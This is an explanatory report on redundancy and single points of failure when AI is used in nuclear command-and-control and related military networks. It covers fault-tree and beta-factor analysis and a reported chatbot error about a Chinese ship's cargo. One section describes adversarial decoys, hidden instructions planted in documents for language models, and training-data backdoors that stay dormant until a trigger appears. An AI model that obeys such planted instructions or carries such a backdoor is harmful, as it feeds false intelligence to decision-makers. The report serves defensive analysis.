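# Avoiding dependence on a single AI system in nuclear-relevant military networks

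## Nuclear-relevant networks and the AI in them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, computers, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and directs its nuclear forces. The American system includes infrared satellites, large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, ground and airborne command posts, and radio links to submerged submarines. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists five functions of NC3, taken from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting nuclear plans, convening the president and advisers, receiving and carrying out the president's orders, and managing the forces. The system must be designed so that the weapons always work as the president orders and nobody can ever use them without that order.

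Armed forces are adding artificial intelligence to these networks and to the much larger set of conventional military and intelligence systems around them. If a single AI system does a job alone, everything that depends on its output is affected when the system makes an error, an adversary manipulates it or its supplier withdraws it. Adding a second system removes that dependence only if the two do not fail together, and they can fail together if they share a supplier, training data or an underlying model.

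The term *nuclear-relevant network* covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, plus the conventional sensors, intelligence tools and planning systems whose outputs can shape a nuclear decision. Nobody has defined precisely where the category ends. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, points out that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that far more networks and sensors feed into them or could. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that the AI in those other systems deserves as much scrutiny as any AI near the launch order.

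### From sensor to president

If Russia launched intercontinental missiles at the United States over the Arctic, the first sign would probably come from the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which detect the heat of rocket motors. As the missiles climbed, they would come within range of ground radars. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest flight paths over the pole, and one in North Dakota precisely tracks missiles over the Arctic. American procedure calls for two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics to confirm an attack, a rule known as dual phenomenology.

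Software separates possible missiles from the background, and operators interpret the result. They have to rule out decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals that an intruder has planted in the network. If the warning still appears real, a series of conferences begins over secure lines. In the early ones, participants assess the warning data. In a missile attack conference, they then confirm the details of the launch and discuss possible responses, and in an execution conference they oversee the sending of orders. According to Hays, the conferences connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which plans and directs nuclear operations.

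To order a strike, a president proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him and chooses among prepared options. A military aide carries the plans in a briefcase. Staff at the command center turn the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it to missile silos, submarines and bombers. The crews check that the message is authentic before they act, and every critical step requires two people.

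All of this has to fit into very little time. According to Hays, an intercontinental attack may give as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles only minutes. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, likewise says the president would have tens of minutes at best, and perhaps far less, to choose a response. This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the warheads arrive. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would launch then, after the first detonations, or only after riding out the whole attack.

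Many nuclear decisions would unfold more slowly. Shanahan notes that leaders in some crises may have days or weeks to deliberate. During that time, officers use intelligence reports, force-status displays and planning documents to form a view of the situation, which will later shape how they judge an ambiguous signal. AI used in these sources can therefore affect how people interpret data from a warning sensor, even if it has no connection to the sensor itself.

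### Redundancy and how it fails

*Redundancy* means having more than one way to perform the same function. The Emergency Action Message travels by ultra-high-frequency radio, by satellite and by very-low-frequency transmission from aircraft, so if one path is lost, the others remain. A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss or error alone makes the whole function fail, such as a program that produces the only combined picture the warning officers look at.

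Redundancy works better with *diversity*, which means that the redundant components differ in design, data, sensor, supplier or method. For example, sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it produces no matching track on a ground radar. Without diversity, several components can fail at once because of something they share, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If two contractors build warning tools on the same base model (the large pretrained model underneath an application), an input that misleads one tool may well mislead the other, and officers who see the two agree will take the agreement for confirmation.

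A warning system can make two kinds of error. It gives a *false alarm* when it reports an attack that is not happening, for example because software classifies space debris as a warhead. It gives a *missed warning* when it fails to report a real attack, for example because a filter designed to remove debris also removes a missile. Adjusting a single detector to make fewer errors of one kind usually causes more of the other.

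People are supposed to catch such errors, but *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes them less likely to do so. A duty officer with four minutes left may accept a "high confidence" label on a screen without opening the radar data behind it. Shanahan expects the tendency to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. A human reviewer is therefore an independent check only if that person has the time and the separate information to disagree.

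### AI inside NC3

Automation has been part of nuclear warning since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data. By the 1970s, American warning satellites automatically recognised infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from background clutter. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, classify today's missile-warning software as rule-based AI. The software identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, then passes the result to human operators for validation. They add that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A fixed set of rules can meet that standard, but a neural network, which derives its behaviour from training examples, is much harder to verify.

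The clearest documented case of newer data fusion is Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. Mishra and Reiner, relying on a 2021 press report, say it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one operating picture. Before Pathfinder, the data was in separate systems, and no one at NORAD could see all of it together. Fusion fixes that weakness, but it also puts one piece of software between hundreds of sensors and the people who use them, and an error in the fusion step could undo the benefit of having so many sensors.

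Other work on warning was still in development when last described. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might overlook. Both projects aim to reduce false alarms or overlooked threats, but only tests on realistic data could establish whether either reduces one error while increasing the other.

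The public evidence on AI in communications and maintenance consists mainly of officers' hopes for it. At a March 2025 conference that Trevithick attended, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said he envisioned AI choosing the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested that AI could predict when equipment will need maintenance and detect trends in cybersecurity. Neither described a fielded system. AI has apparently advanced furthest in cybersecurity. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) mention NC3 cybersecurity as an area where progress has continued, although they judge that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses as a whole lower priority.

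Decision support is closer to the president. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said the command was developing AI-enabled tools to help leaders respond to complex, time-sensitive situations. He later said that a planner who today would ask the president for a couple of hours to work out how to execute an instruction might instead return with options in a couple of minutes. He also wanted help with intelligence products and with tracking the status of his own forces. The president would still choose, but from options that software had helped to draft.

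Informed people disagree about how far all this amounts to "AI in NC3". Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear command. Yet in March of that year Cotton had told the Senate of opportunities to move toward "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", and Mishra and Reiner take his testimony as a sign that integration is gaining momentum. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI, since some definitions include the rule-based software that warning systems have used for decades. But Cotton was clearly talking about something new, and Shanahan's statement is too strong as a description of American intentions. Hays's narrower claim that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3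 fits the evidence better.

Outsiders cannot tell which machine-learning models, if any, now run on operational warning or planning systems, or who supplies them. The Pentagon also classifies the directives it uses to certify NC3 systems, as Hays notes, so the standard an AI component would have to meet is secret.

### AI in conventional and intelligence systems

The evidence is much firmer outside NC3. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to apply AI to surveillance data, chiefly to detect objects faster than analysts could. Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon now focuses on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran. Agahi adds that AI helped identify potential targets in that war and made targeting faster. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics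 warned that AI targeting may now move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

These were conventional uses, but their outputs could influence a nuclear decision in a few steps. Suppose an image-recognition model flags mobile missile launchers leaving their garrisons. An analyst writes that the adversary is dispersing its forces, and a planner takes this as a sign of preparation for war. When a satellite then detects an ambiguous heat signature, the officers in the conference already expect an attack. If the model had mistaken trucks for launchers, nothing in the warning system would reveal the mistake.

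Equipment shared by nuclear and conventional forces also makes it easier for conventional military AI to reach nuclear networks. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites are certified for nuclear use but carry mostly conventional communications. The Pentagon is also building Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to link sensors, weapons and command posts across all the services with AI-enabled data fusion. The effort is intended for conventional operations, but Hays regards its core tools, such as automated threat detection, as directly relevant to NC3 modernisation.

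*How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a RAND study of command and control (C2) commissioned by Britain's foreign ministry, found that AI and greater connectivity can improve coordination and decision support but also create new dependencies. Critical military functions now rely on cloud services, commercial satellites and undersea cables, which armed forces do not control. The study concluded that the current balance of trends is potentially destabilising.

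Shanahan thinks these systems will almost certainly use more AI. The path its outputs take afterwards is largely unknown. He writes that few studies cover the full range of systems that influence nuclear decisions, and that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. Decision-makers may therefore be unaware that AI has shaped what they know.

### General-purpose chatbots

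Large language models, the technology behind products such as ChatGPT, are the least obvious way for AI to influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan considers them an underestimated risk, and arguably a more immediate one than other AI. In 2025, he said that US federal agencies were piloting generative AI and that some departments had approved models tailored for government use. He called wider adoption "inevitable" and thought it highly likely that armed forces would adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision.

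In the mundane danger he has in mind, a staff officer asks a chatbot to condense a long set of reports, the summary goes into a briefing, and a second office uses the briefing in an assessment that reaches nuclear planners. No one records that a model filtered the facts. If several offices use the same approved model, their assessments may repeat the same omission and look like independent agreement.

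Shanahan presents this as a risk and reports no case of it. He judged the models of 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. That part of his argument will weaken as models improve, but the problem of attribution will remain, because even a very accurate model is a shared dependency if nobody knows where its output went. He proposes that, at a minimum, US leaders require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

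### China, Russia, Britain and France

Shanahan found no evidence of direct integration in any nuclear state, but he names no specific programme in China, Russia, Britain or France. For those four, it is safer to treat the question as open than to take his finding as proof of restraint. He also observes that the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred in some other nuclear-armed states than in the United States, which would make indirect influence harder to trace there.

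Hays urges American planners to expect China and Russia to build increasingly sophisticated AI into their own NC3. This is a forecast, and planners tend to prepare for the worse case. China has at least taken a public position on human control, in a joint statement with the United States. Russia did not join that statement or the earlier one by the three Western nuclear powers.

The British radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire contributes to American missile warning, so the two countries' warning arrangements overlap. Each new British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the Trident submarines, with instructions to follow if all communications are lost. These letters are a fallback that needs no working network or software. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) is the full report of research the British government commissioned on the conventional side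 of the problem. France joined Britain and the United States in their 2022 statement on human control.

### Commitments to human control

That statement was a working paper the three governments submitted at the United Nations. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They did not mention AI. The US State Department put nearly the same sentence into its draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons, as Shanahan records.

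In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement in Lima that humans, not AI, must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Congress adopted its own policy in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under section 1638, as Hays reproduces it, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether in the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities or the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp still called the statement with China a first step, with much work remaining. Congress passes a new authorisation act each year, so anyone relying on section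 1638 should check it against later acts.

These commitments guard against a machine launching weapons by itself, but they do much less about the information on which a person acts. The word "informing" in the Western and American formulas partly covers that information, but an armed force can satisfy it by having an officer review the software's output. Neuman's remarks in March 2025 show why such a review may accomplish little. He argued that a human must stay in the loop because, if the data were corrupted, there would be no way of knowing whether an AI output was sound. He gave that human the job of making sure the data is right, which an officer who has only the AI's output cannot do.

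Hays warns that nominal human oversight often collapses under time pressure, complexity and automation bias, and Shanahan doubts that anyone in a real crisis would have time to ask how AI had shaped the intelligence. Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at STRATCOM, said in August 2026 that AI may let adversaries enhance cyberattacks or speed up targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

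A president could therefore make the decision personally and comply with all these commitments even though a single model had filtered the sensor tracks, summarised the intelligence and drafted the options. To prevent that, a designer has to know which AI outputs reach the president's briefing and how many of them come from the same system.

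## Finding where a network depends on one AI system

An AI system can cause the function that depends on it to fail in four ways. It can err on input unlike anything in its training, an adversary can deceive or corrupt it, an update can change its behaviour, or it can become unavailable. Operators reliably notice only an outage, because the screen goes blank, whereas a system that is running but wrong usually leaves the screen looking normal.

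### Four ways to fail

Developers build a machine-learning model by adjusting a large set of numbers until the model's outputs match a set of examples. The outputs are usually good when the input resembles those examples. The model still returns an answer when the input is different, but the method doesn't guarantee that the answer makes sense.

Suppose a model sorts objects into missiles and debris. It computes a score for each category and converts the two scores into percentages that add up to 100. With the standard formula, a missile score 3.5 points above the debris score becomes "97% missile", whether both scores are high or both are very low. An object of a type that the developers never included can therefore be labeled "97% missile" even though it fits neither category. Nuclear warning is especially prone to this problem because nobody has recordings of a real attack with intercontinental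 missiles, so developers have to train on test flights, space launches and simulations.

Language models have a similar weakness. They generate text that is likely given their training and input. If the input does not answer a question, a model may still produce a plausible but false answer, called a hallucination. False answers are as fluent as true ones, so an operator needs separate information about the subject to spot them.

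An adversary can cause the same kind of error on purpose, and one way is to manipulate the input. A state that has studied a classifier can shape a decoy so that the classifier labels it a missile, or disguise a missile so that the classifier labels it debris. With a language model, an adversary can plant false documents where the model will find them, or hide instructions inside a document. Hidden instructions sometimes work because the model receives its instructions and the text it must summarise in one stream and does not always distinguish between them. The security company Recorded Future (2025) warned that Chinese counterintelligence organisations might use generative AI to make false but convincing material that misleads Western analysts, though it did not describe a known operation.

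The other way is to corrupt the system itself. An intruder who can add examples to the training data can teach a model to behave normally except when a particular pattern appears. Ordinary tests will not reveal the flaw because they don't contain the pattern. An intruder with access to the computers can also alter the finished model or the software around it. Operators are unlikely to notice, because a competent adversary will try to keep the outputs looking normal.

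Deception can also do harm by making people doubt true information. Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, argued in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). His own staff had made fakes as pranks, and he thought people outside the inner circle probably could not have recognised them as fake. An officer in a warning centre who has seen many convincing fakes may dismiss evidence of a real attack.

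Updates can cause problems even without an enemy attack. Retraining changes many of a model's parameters at once, so improving it in one respect can make it worse in another. Suppose the old version of a missile classifier got 40 of 1,000 test tracks wrong and the new version gets 25 wrong, but 20 of those 25 errors are on tracks that the old version classified correctly. Officers who had learned when to distrust the old version would then distrust the new one in the wrong cases.

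Smaller changes can have the same effect, such as a new alarm threshold, a reworded standing instruction to a language model or a different filter on its answers. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can make these changes without changing the product's name. Even if the supplier provides a new version number, operators will not know how the model's behaviour has changed until someone reruns the old test cases. Any earlier approval of the system was based on tests of a version no longer in use.

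A power failure, a cut cable, a cyberattack, an overloaded data centre or an expired licence can make a system unavailable. So can an order, as when President Trump told the federal government in early 2026 to stop using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Claude had until recently been the only model authorised in classified settings. Operators normally notice an outage at once, but they may miss it if a display keeps showing the last picture it received or a program switches to a smaller backup model without alerting anyone.

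Automation bias makes these failures more dangerous because most of them leave no obvious sign. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, suggested that an intelligence analyst might hesitate to challenge a system reputed to know everything. An error would then pass to every person and program that uses the system's output. Shanahan warns that even seemingly minor errors could have disproportionate consequences once several AI models operate in connected systems.

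### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's answer. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They describe an intelligence report that circulated across the US military with the claim that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Four anonymous sources told CNN about the episode, and neither the Pentagon nor the command that supplied the original information responded to CNN's request for comment. Many other outlets have retold the story, but they all rely on CNN's reporting and so do not independently confirm it.

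The chain began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a special operations analyst then asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the material on board as nuclear-related.

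The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives a slightly different version, in which the analyst fed both the classified and the public material to the chatbot. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because an analyst who had supplied all the documents could have checked the answer against them. If the software fetched documents by itself, the error may have started with one that the analyst never opened.

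The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst did not detect the mistake and then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. This second use may have done as much damage as the first, because it made the chatbot's answer hard to distinguish from a report that an analyst had assembled from the sources by hand. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are accustomed to treating documents in this format as reliable.

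The second use of AI did not provide a second opinion either, because the analyst asked only for the text to be put into the right form. Even a better model from a different company would probably have repeated the false claim unless the analyst had also asked it to check the claim against the evidence.

Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had prepared it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. They caught the error by looking beyond the finished document to how the analyst had produced it. According to Ynetnews, officials decided to do this only shortly before the planned boarding, which suggests that they did it because the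 stakes were high, rather than because every such report had to pass this check. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, there is no public information about what verification, if any, took place earlier.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, which model it ran on, or what the ship was carrying. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot judge what kind of error this was. The chatbot may have mistaken a dual-use industrial part for a weapons component, as a tired human analyst might, or it may have invented an item that appears nowhere in the evidence. These two errors call for different tests. The episode looks like a hallucination, and the press has treated it as one, but a false or misleading source document could have produced the same result.

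It is also uncertain how close the two countries came to fighting. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", and headlines repeated the phrase. TechRadar's headline called the cargo "nuclear arms", although the intelligence report described only components. The Maritime Executive more cautiously judged that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident and, in the wrong circumstances, could have started a broader conflict.

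This episode closely resembles the danger Shanahan had described in September 2025, of a chatbot's unattributed output reaching decision-makers. It involved no warning system or nuclear weapon, but the false claim was about nuclear weapons, and the other country had them.

### Why a variety of tools did not help

Several officials told CNN that different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single set of standards for verifying their output, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Someone counting products might have concluded that the network was diverse.

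That variety gave no protection because, as far as anyone has reported, only one chatbot assessed the cargo. A second tool reduces dependence when someone gives it the same question and compares the answers before anybody acts on them. If ten offices each use a different chatbot for their own reports, each report still depends on a single chatbot, and the network has ten single points of failure, each affecting a smaller area.

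An office using a government product and another using a commercial one may also depend on the same base model. A former senior official told CNN that "the internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times. Designers should measure how often two such tools make the same mistake, rather than assume that different branding makes them independent.

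The lack of a common standard made the situation worse, since people who received a report could not know what checks it had passed. One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations had also turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some officials spoke of pressure to produce intelligence faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These are the impressions of unnamed people and give no error rate. The number of users is better documented. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users of its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, and at that scale even a rare error will occur often.

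### Drawing a dependency map

Shanahan wants armed forces to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely routes to the most dangerous, and to share the results with senior leaders. He does not set out a method, but *fault tree analysis*, which reliability engineers use, suits the purpose. Engineers start with a failure they want to avoid and work backwards through everything that could cause it. Applying this method to a network that includes AI takes four steps.

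The designer starts by listing the network's functions, such as "confirm a missile launch" or "report which of our bombers are ready". The list should contain functions instead of products because one product may serve several functions and one function may need several products. Each entry should include who receives the output, how soon they need it and what would count as failure. A warning function can fail in at least three ways: a false alarm, a missed warning or no output at all. Each needs separate analysis because a design that guards well against one may be weak against another.

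The second step is to trace every input and output. The designer starts from what the decision-maker sees and works back to the original observation, noting each program and person that changed the information on the way. Formal system diagrams are not enough for this because they show computers and cables, while the critical connections in the ship case were an analyst typing a question and then asking for a formatted report. A more reliable method is to take a recent finished product, such as a morning intelligence brief, and ask its contributors where each important sentence came from.

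The designer must also trace outputs forward to find out who else uses them. A summary tool that an office considers unimportant because it only saves typing may be part of a nuclear-relevant network.

In the third step, the designer records what each component depends on, to find dependencies shared by components that look separate. The record should cover eight layers.

The first two are sensor data and training data. If two models receive the same false radar track, both may report a missile, even if their developers built them very differently. Missing information can do as much harm. In February 2026, a US missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. According to a Los Angeles Times report recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators identified two central failures, a missed note in which an intelligence analyst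 had identified the site as a school and systems that did not communicate with each other. A second model working from records without that note would have been no more likely to find the error. Shared training data is a less visible link between models. If two developers trained their classifiers with the same launch simulator, both classifiers may fail on a missile that the simulator does not represent.

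The designer next identifies the base model and the software around it. Suppliers often put another company's model inside their own product, so the product's name often doesn't show which model it uses. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that during the Iran war, satellite data, signals intelligence and other information flowed into programs from contractors such as Palantir, while tools such as Claude sifted the data and flagged possible targets. A designer who recorded only the contractor could overlook a dependence on Anthropic, which makes Claude. Two different models can also fail together if the same faulty program retrieves their documents or converts their data.

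The physical layers that AI models can share are the cloud and the chips. Two models in the same data centre can lose power together, and an intruder who controls the shared computers may be able to alter both. Models at different sites can still use the same type of AI chip and the same low-level software to run it, so one security flaw or faulty patch could affect them all.

The last two layers are the supplier and the contract. One company may sell two quite different models, and a bankruptcy, a strike or a compromised employee there would affect both. Contracts need their own entry because a single agreement or authorisation can cover products from several companies, and ending it would remove them all. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo, written when the department was removing Anthropic's models, hinted that they were in use in areas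 including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. The memo does not identify any function, but a designer of a nuclear-relevant network still has reason to ask what a change of supplier would disable.

Some suppliers will refuse to reveal their base model or training data. The designer should then write "unknown" and treat that layer as shared until the supplier provides evidence that it is not. This rule will sometimes overstate a dependence, but the opposite rule would treat a supplier's refusal to disclose as proof of diversity.

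The fourth step is to find the smallest sets of failures that stop the function or falsify its output, which engineers call *minimal cut sets*. If every member of such a set fails, the function fails, but if any one member works, the rest are not enough to cause the failure. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member. To find the sets, the designer writes the failure as a statement built from "and" and "or", replaces each component with its possible causes, and deletes every set that contains a smaller one.

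### An invented warning cell

A small, hypothetical warning cell has two minutes to report whether missiles are on their way. It receives data from an infrared satellite and a ground radar. A converter program puts both feeds into one format with common time and position stamps. An AI model, the "fusion model", merges the feeds and declares a missile only if both support it. A language model turns the result into a three-sentence summary. The duty officer reads the summary and passes the assessment to a warning conference.

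The officer has a panel that shows whether each feed is live, but cannot see the raw data. Both AI models run in the same data centre, receive updates through the same channel and are covered by one contract. The cell would look well protected on a briefing slide, because it has two sensors that rely on different physics, two different AI models and a human at the end.

Consider a false alarm first. Judging by the slide alone, it could happen in three ways:

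False alarm = (infrared feed wrong **and** radar feed wrong) **or** fusion model wrong **or** language model wrong

The two feeds form a pair, which is what dual phenomenology is meant to achieve. But both of them pass through the converter. The infrared feed that reaches the fusion model can be wrong because of the infrared sensor (I) or the converter (C), and the radar feed can be wrong because of the radar (R) or the converter. The pair therefore becomes:

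(I **or** C) **and** (R **or** C)

Multiplying this out gives four sets: I with R, I with C, R with C, and C alone. Since C alone is enough, the designer deletes the two larger sets that contain it, which leaves C alone and I with R. An intruder who inserts a fake missile at the converter can make it appear in both feeds, so the fusion model will receive matching reports that seem to come from two sensors.

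The designer then does the same for the two AI models. Each can be wrong because of a fault of its own (F for the fusion model, L for the language model), a bad update (U) or an intruder in the data centre (D). The complete result is:

False alarm = C **or** F **or** L **or** U **or** D **or** (I **and** R)

The cell has five single points of failure for false alarms. Its two sensors protect it only when the problem is in one of them.

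The result for missed warnings is worse. Suppose a real missile has climbed high enough for both sensors to detect it. Because the fusion model needs both feeds to declare a missile, either sensor can now defeat the function alone:

Missed warning = I **or** R **or** C **or** F **or** L **or** U **or** D

The rule that guards against one faulty sensor raising an alarm also lets one faulty sensor suppress a warning. There are seven single points of failure and no pairs.

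The third failure is that the cell produces no summary at all. For this failure, the designer has to add the contract (K), because both models become unavailable if it ends. If only one feed stops, the cell still produces a summary but cannot confirm an attack.

| What fails | False alarm | Missed warning | No summary | What the duty officer notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared sensor (I) | Only together with R | Alone | Only together with R | A stopped feed, but not a wrong one |
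| Radar (R) | Only together with I | Alone | Only together with I | A stopped feed, but not a wrong one |
| Converter (C) | Alone | Alone | Alone | Both feeds stopping, but not false data |
| Fusion model (F) | Alone | Alone | Alone | An outage, but not a wrong result |
| Language model (L) | Alone | Alone | Alone | An outage, but not a wrong summary |
| Update channel (U) | Alone | Alone | Alone | A crash, and perhaps a new version number |
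| Data centre (D) | Alone, if an intruder controls it | Alone, if an intruder controls it | Alone | An outage, but probably not an intruder |
| Contract (K) | No | No | Alone | Usually a notice in advance |

The language model probably gets the least attention in such a design because its job seems clerical. Suppose the fusion model outputs "possible missile, radar return weak, low confidence", and the language model shortens this to "missile detected by infrared and radar". The officer receives a false alarm even though no sensor has failed and the fusion model has reported its uncertainty correctly. In the ship case, too, the formatting step helped hide how weak the evidence was.

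The equations do not count the officer as a separate safeguard against such a mistake, because the officer has no raw data to compare with the summary, and the morning intelligence brief would be little help if the intelligence staff wrote it with a tool built on the same base model. The officer would count as a separate safeguard if they had a display of the raw feeds, the training to read it and enough of the two minutes left. A false summary from the language model would then cause a false alarm only if there was a second failure.

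The layers beneath the fusion model are also worth examining. If its developer trained it only on simulated launches with ordinary flight paths, it might discard a missile on an unusually low path as debris. This failure appears in the equation only as F, but recording its cause helps the designer decide what to test and recognize that a replacement trained with the same simulator might discard the same missile.

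The designer can sensibly start with the single points of failure that can falsify the output without the officer noticing. In this cell they are the converter, the two models, the update channel and the data centre, plus either sensor for a missed warning. The contract can wait a little, because its loss would be visible and would probably come with notice. The designer should redraw the map after every update, new data source or change of supplier, since any of these can create a new shared layer.

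The equations treat each component as either working or failed. This suits a cable better than an AI model, which may be right on 990 inputs and wrong on the next ten. When the map contains a pair of models, the protection they give depends on how often each is wrong and whether they are wrong about the same inputs. Counting the sets doesn't measure either of these, so the designer also needs probabilities.

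## Calculating what a second or third system adds

A second AI system helps only on the inputs where the first one fails. Suppose that two models each miss 1% of real missiles, and that the network raises an alarm if either of them reports one. The network then misses a missile only when both models miss it:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Testing each model separately gives the first factor but not the second, and the value of the pair depends on the second. The 1% and the rates in the examples below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real system.

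### Independent failures

Suppose two models each miss 1% of missiles. Out of 10,000 missiles, the first model misses 100. If the models fail independently, the second is no more likely to miss those 100 than any others, so it misses 1% of them, or one missile. The pair therefore misses 0.01% of missiles, one hundredth of the rate for a single model. A third independent model with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.0001%, or one missile in a million.

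This arithmetic assumes that the models fail completely independently, which Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, considers rarely, and probably never, justified. He therefore regards it as little more than a curiosity that, in theory, engineers could make a system as reliable as they liked by adding more poor components. Even a modest departure from independence greatly reduces the benefit. If the second model misses 30 of the 100 missiles that the first one missed, the pair fails 0.3% of the time, which is only about a threefold improvement. A test of the second model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because its overall miss rate could still be 1%.

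### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with the *beta-factor model*. The factor β is the share of a component's failures whose cause also makes the other components fail. If a component fails with probability p, shared causes account for βp of that and the component's own faults for the remaining (1−β)p. A pair fails if a shared cause occurs, or if both components happen to fail for reasons of their own:

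P(both fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)²

The formula ignores the chance that a shared-cause failure and separate failures of both models happen at once, which is negligible at low failure rates. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 0.11%. The second model therefore reduces failures about ninefold, compared with a hundredfold if the two models failed independently. The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the remaining failures.

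| Share of failures in common (β) | Both models fail | Gain over one model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 100-fold |
| 0.07 | 0.08% | 13-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.40% | 2.5-fold |
| 1 (always together) | 1% | None |

According to Littlewood, a 1981 study of hardware systems claimed to have some data for values from 0.07 to 0.4. This range shows how much dependence engineers have found reasonable to expect in ordinary redundant equipment, but it is not evidence about AI models.

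The gain cannot exceed 1/β, however many components the designer adds. With β = 0.1 the limit is tenfold, and a second model nearly reaches it. Adding a third would reduce the failure rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas keeping two models and halving β to 0.05 would reduce it to 0.059%. A designer with money for one more improvement should therefore usually spend it on removing a shared cause.

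The model also affects how reliable each component has to be. Littlewood repeats an example from the 1981 study in which two of three components must work and the whole system must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail about 18 times in 1,000. With realistic common causes of failure included, each has to fail fewer than 5 times in 1,000.

β may change as models improve, so a designer who holds it fixed in the formula may mispredict the effect of better models. Suppose developers halve each model's failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%. If they remove shared and separate failures in equal proportion, β stays at 0.1 and the pair's failure rate also falls by about half, to 0.05%. If they remove only separate failures, the shared 0.1% remains, β rises to 0.2, and the pair still fails about 0.10% of the time. Littlewood found little hard evidence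 on which case is closer to what happens in practice.

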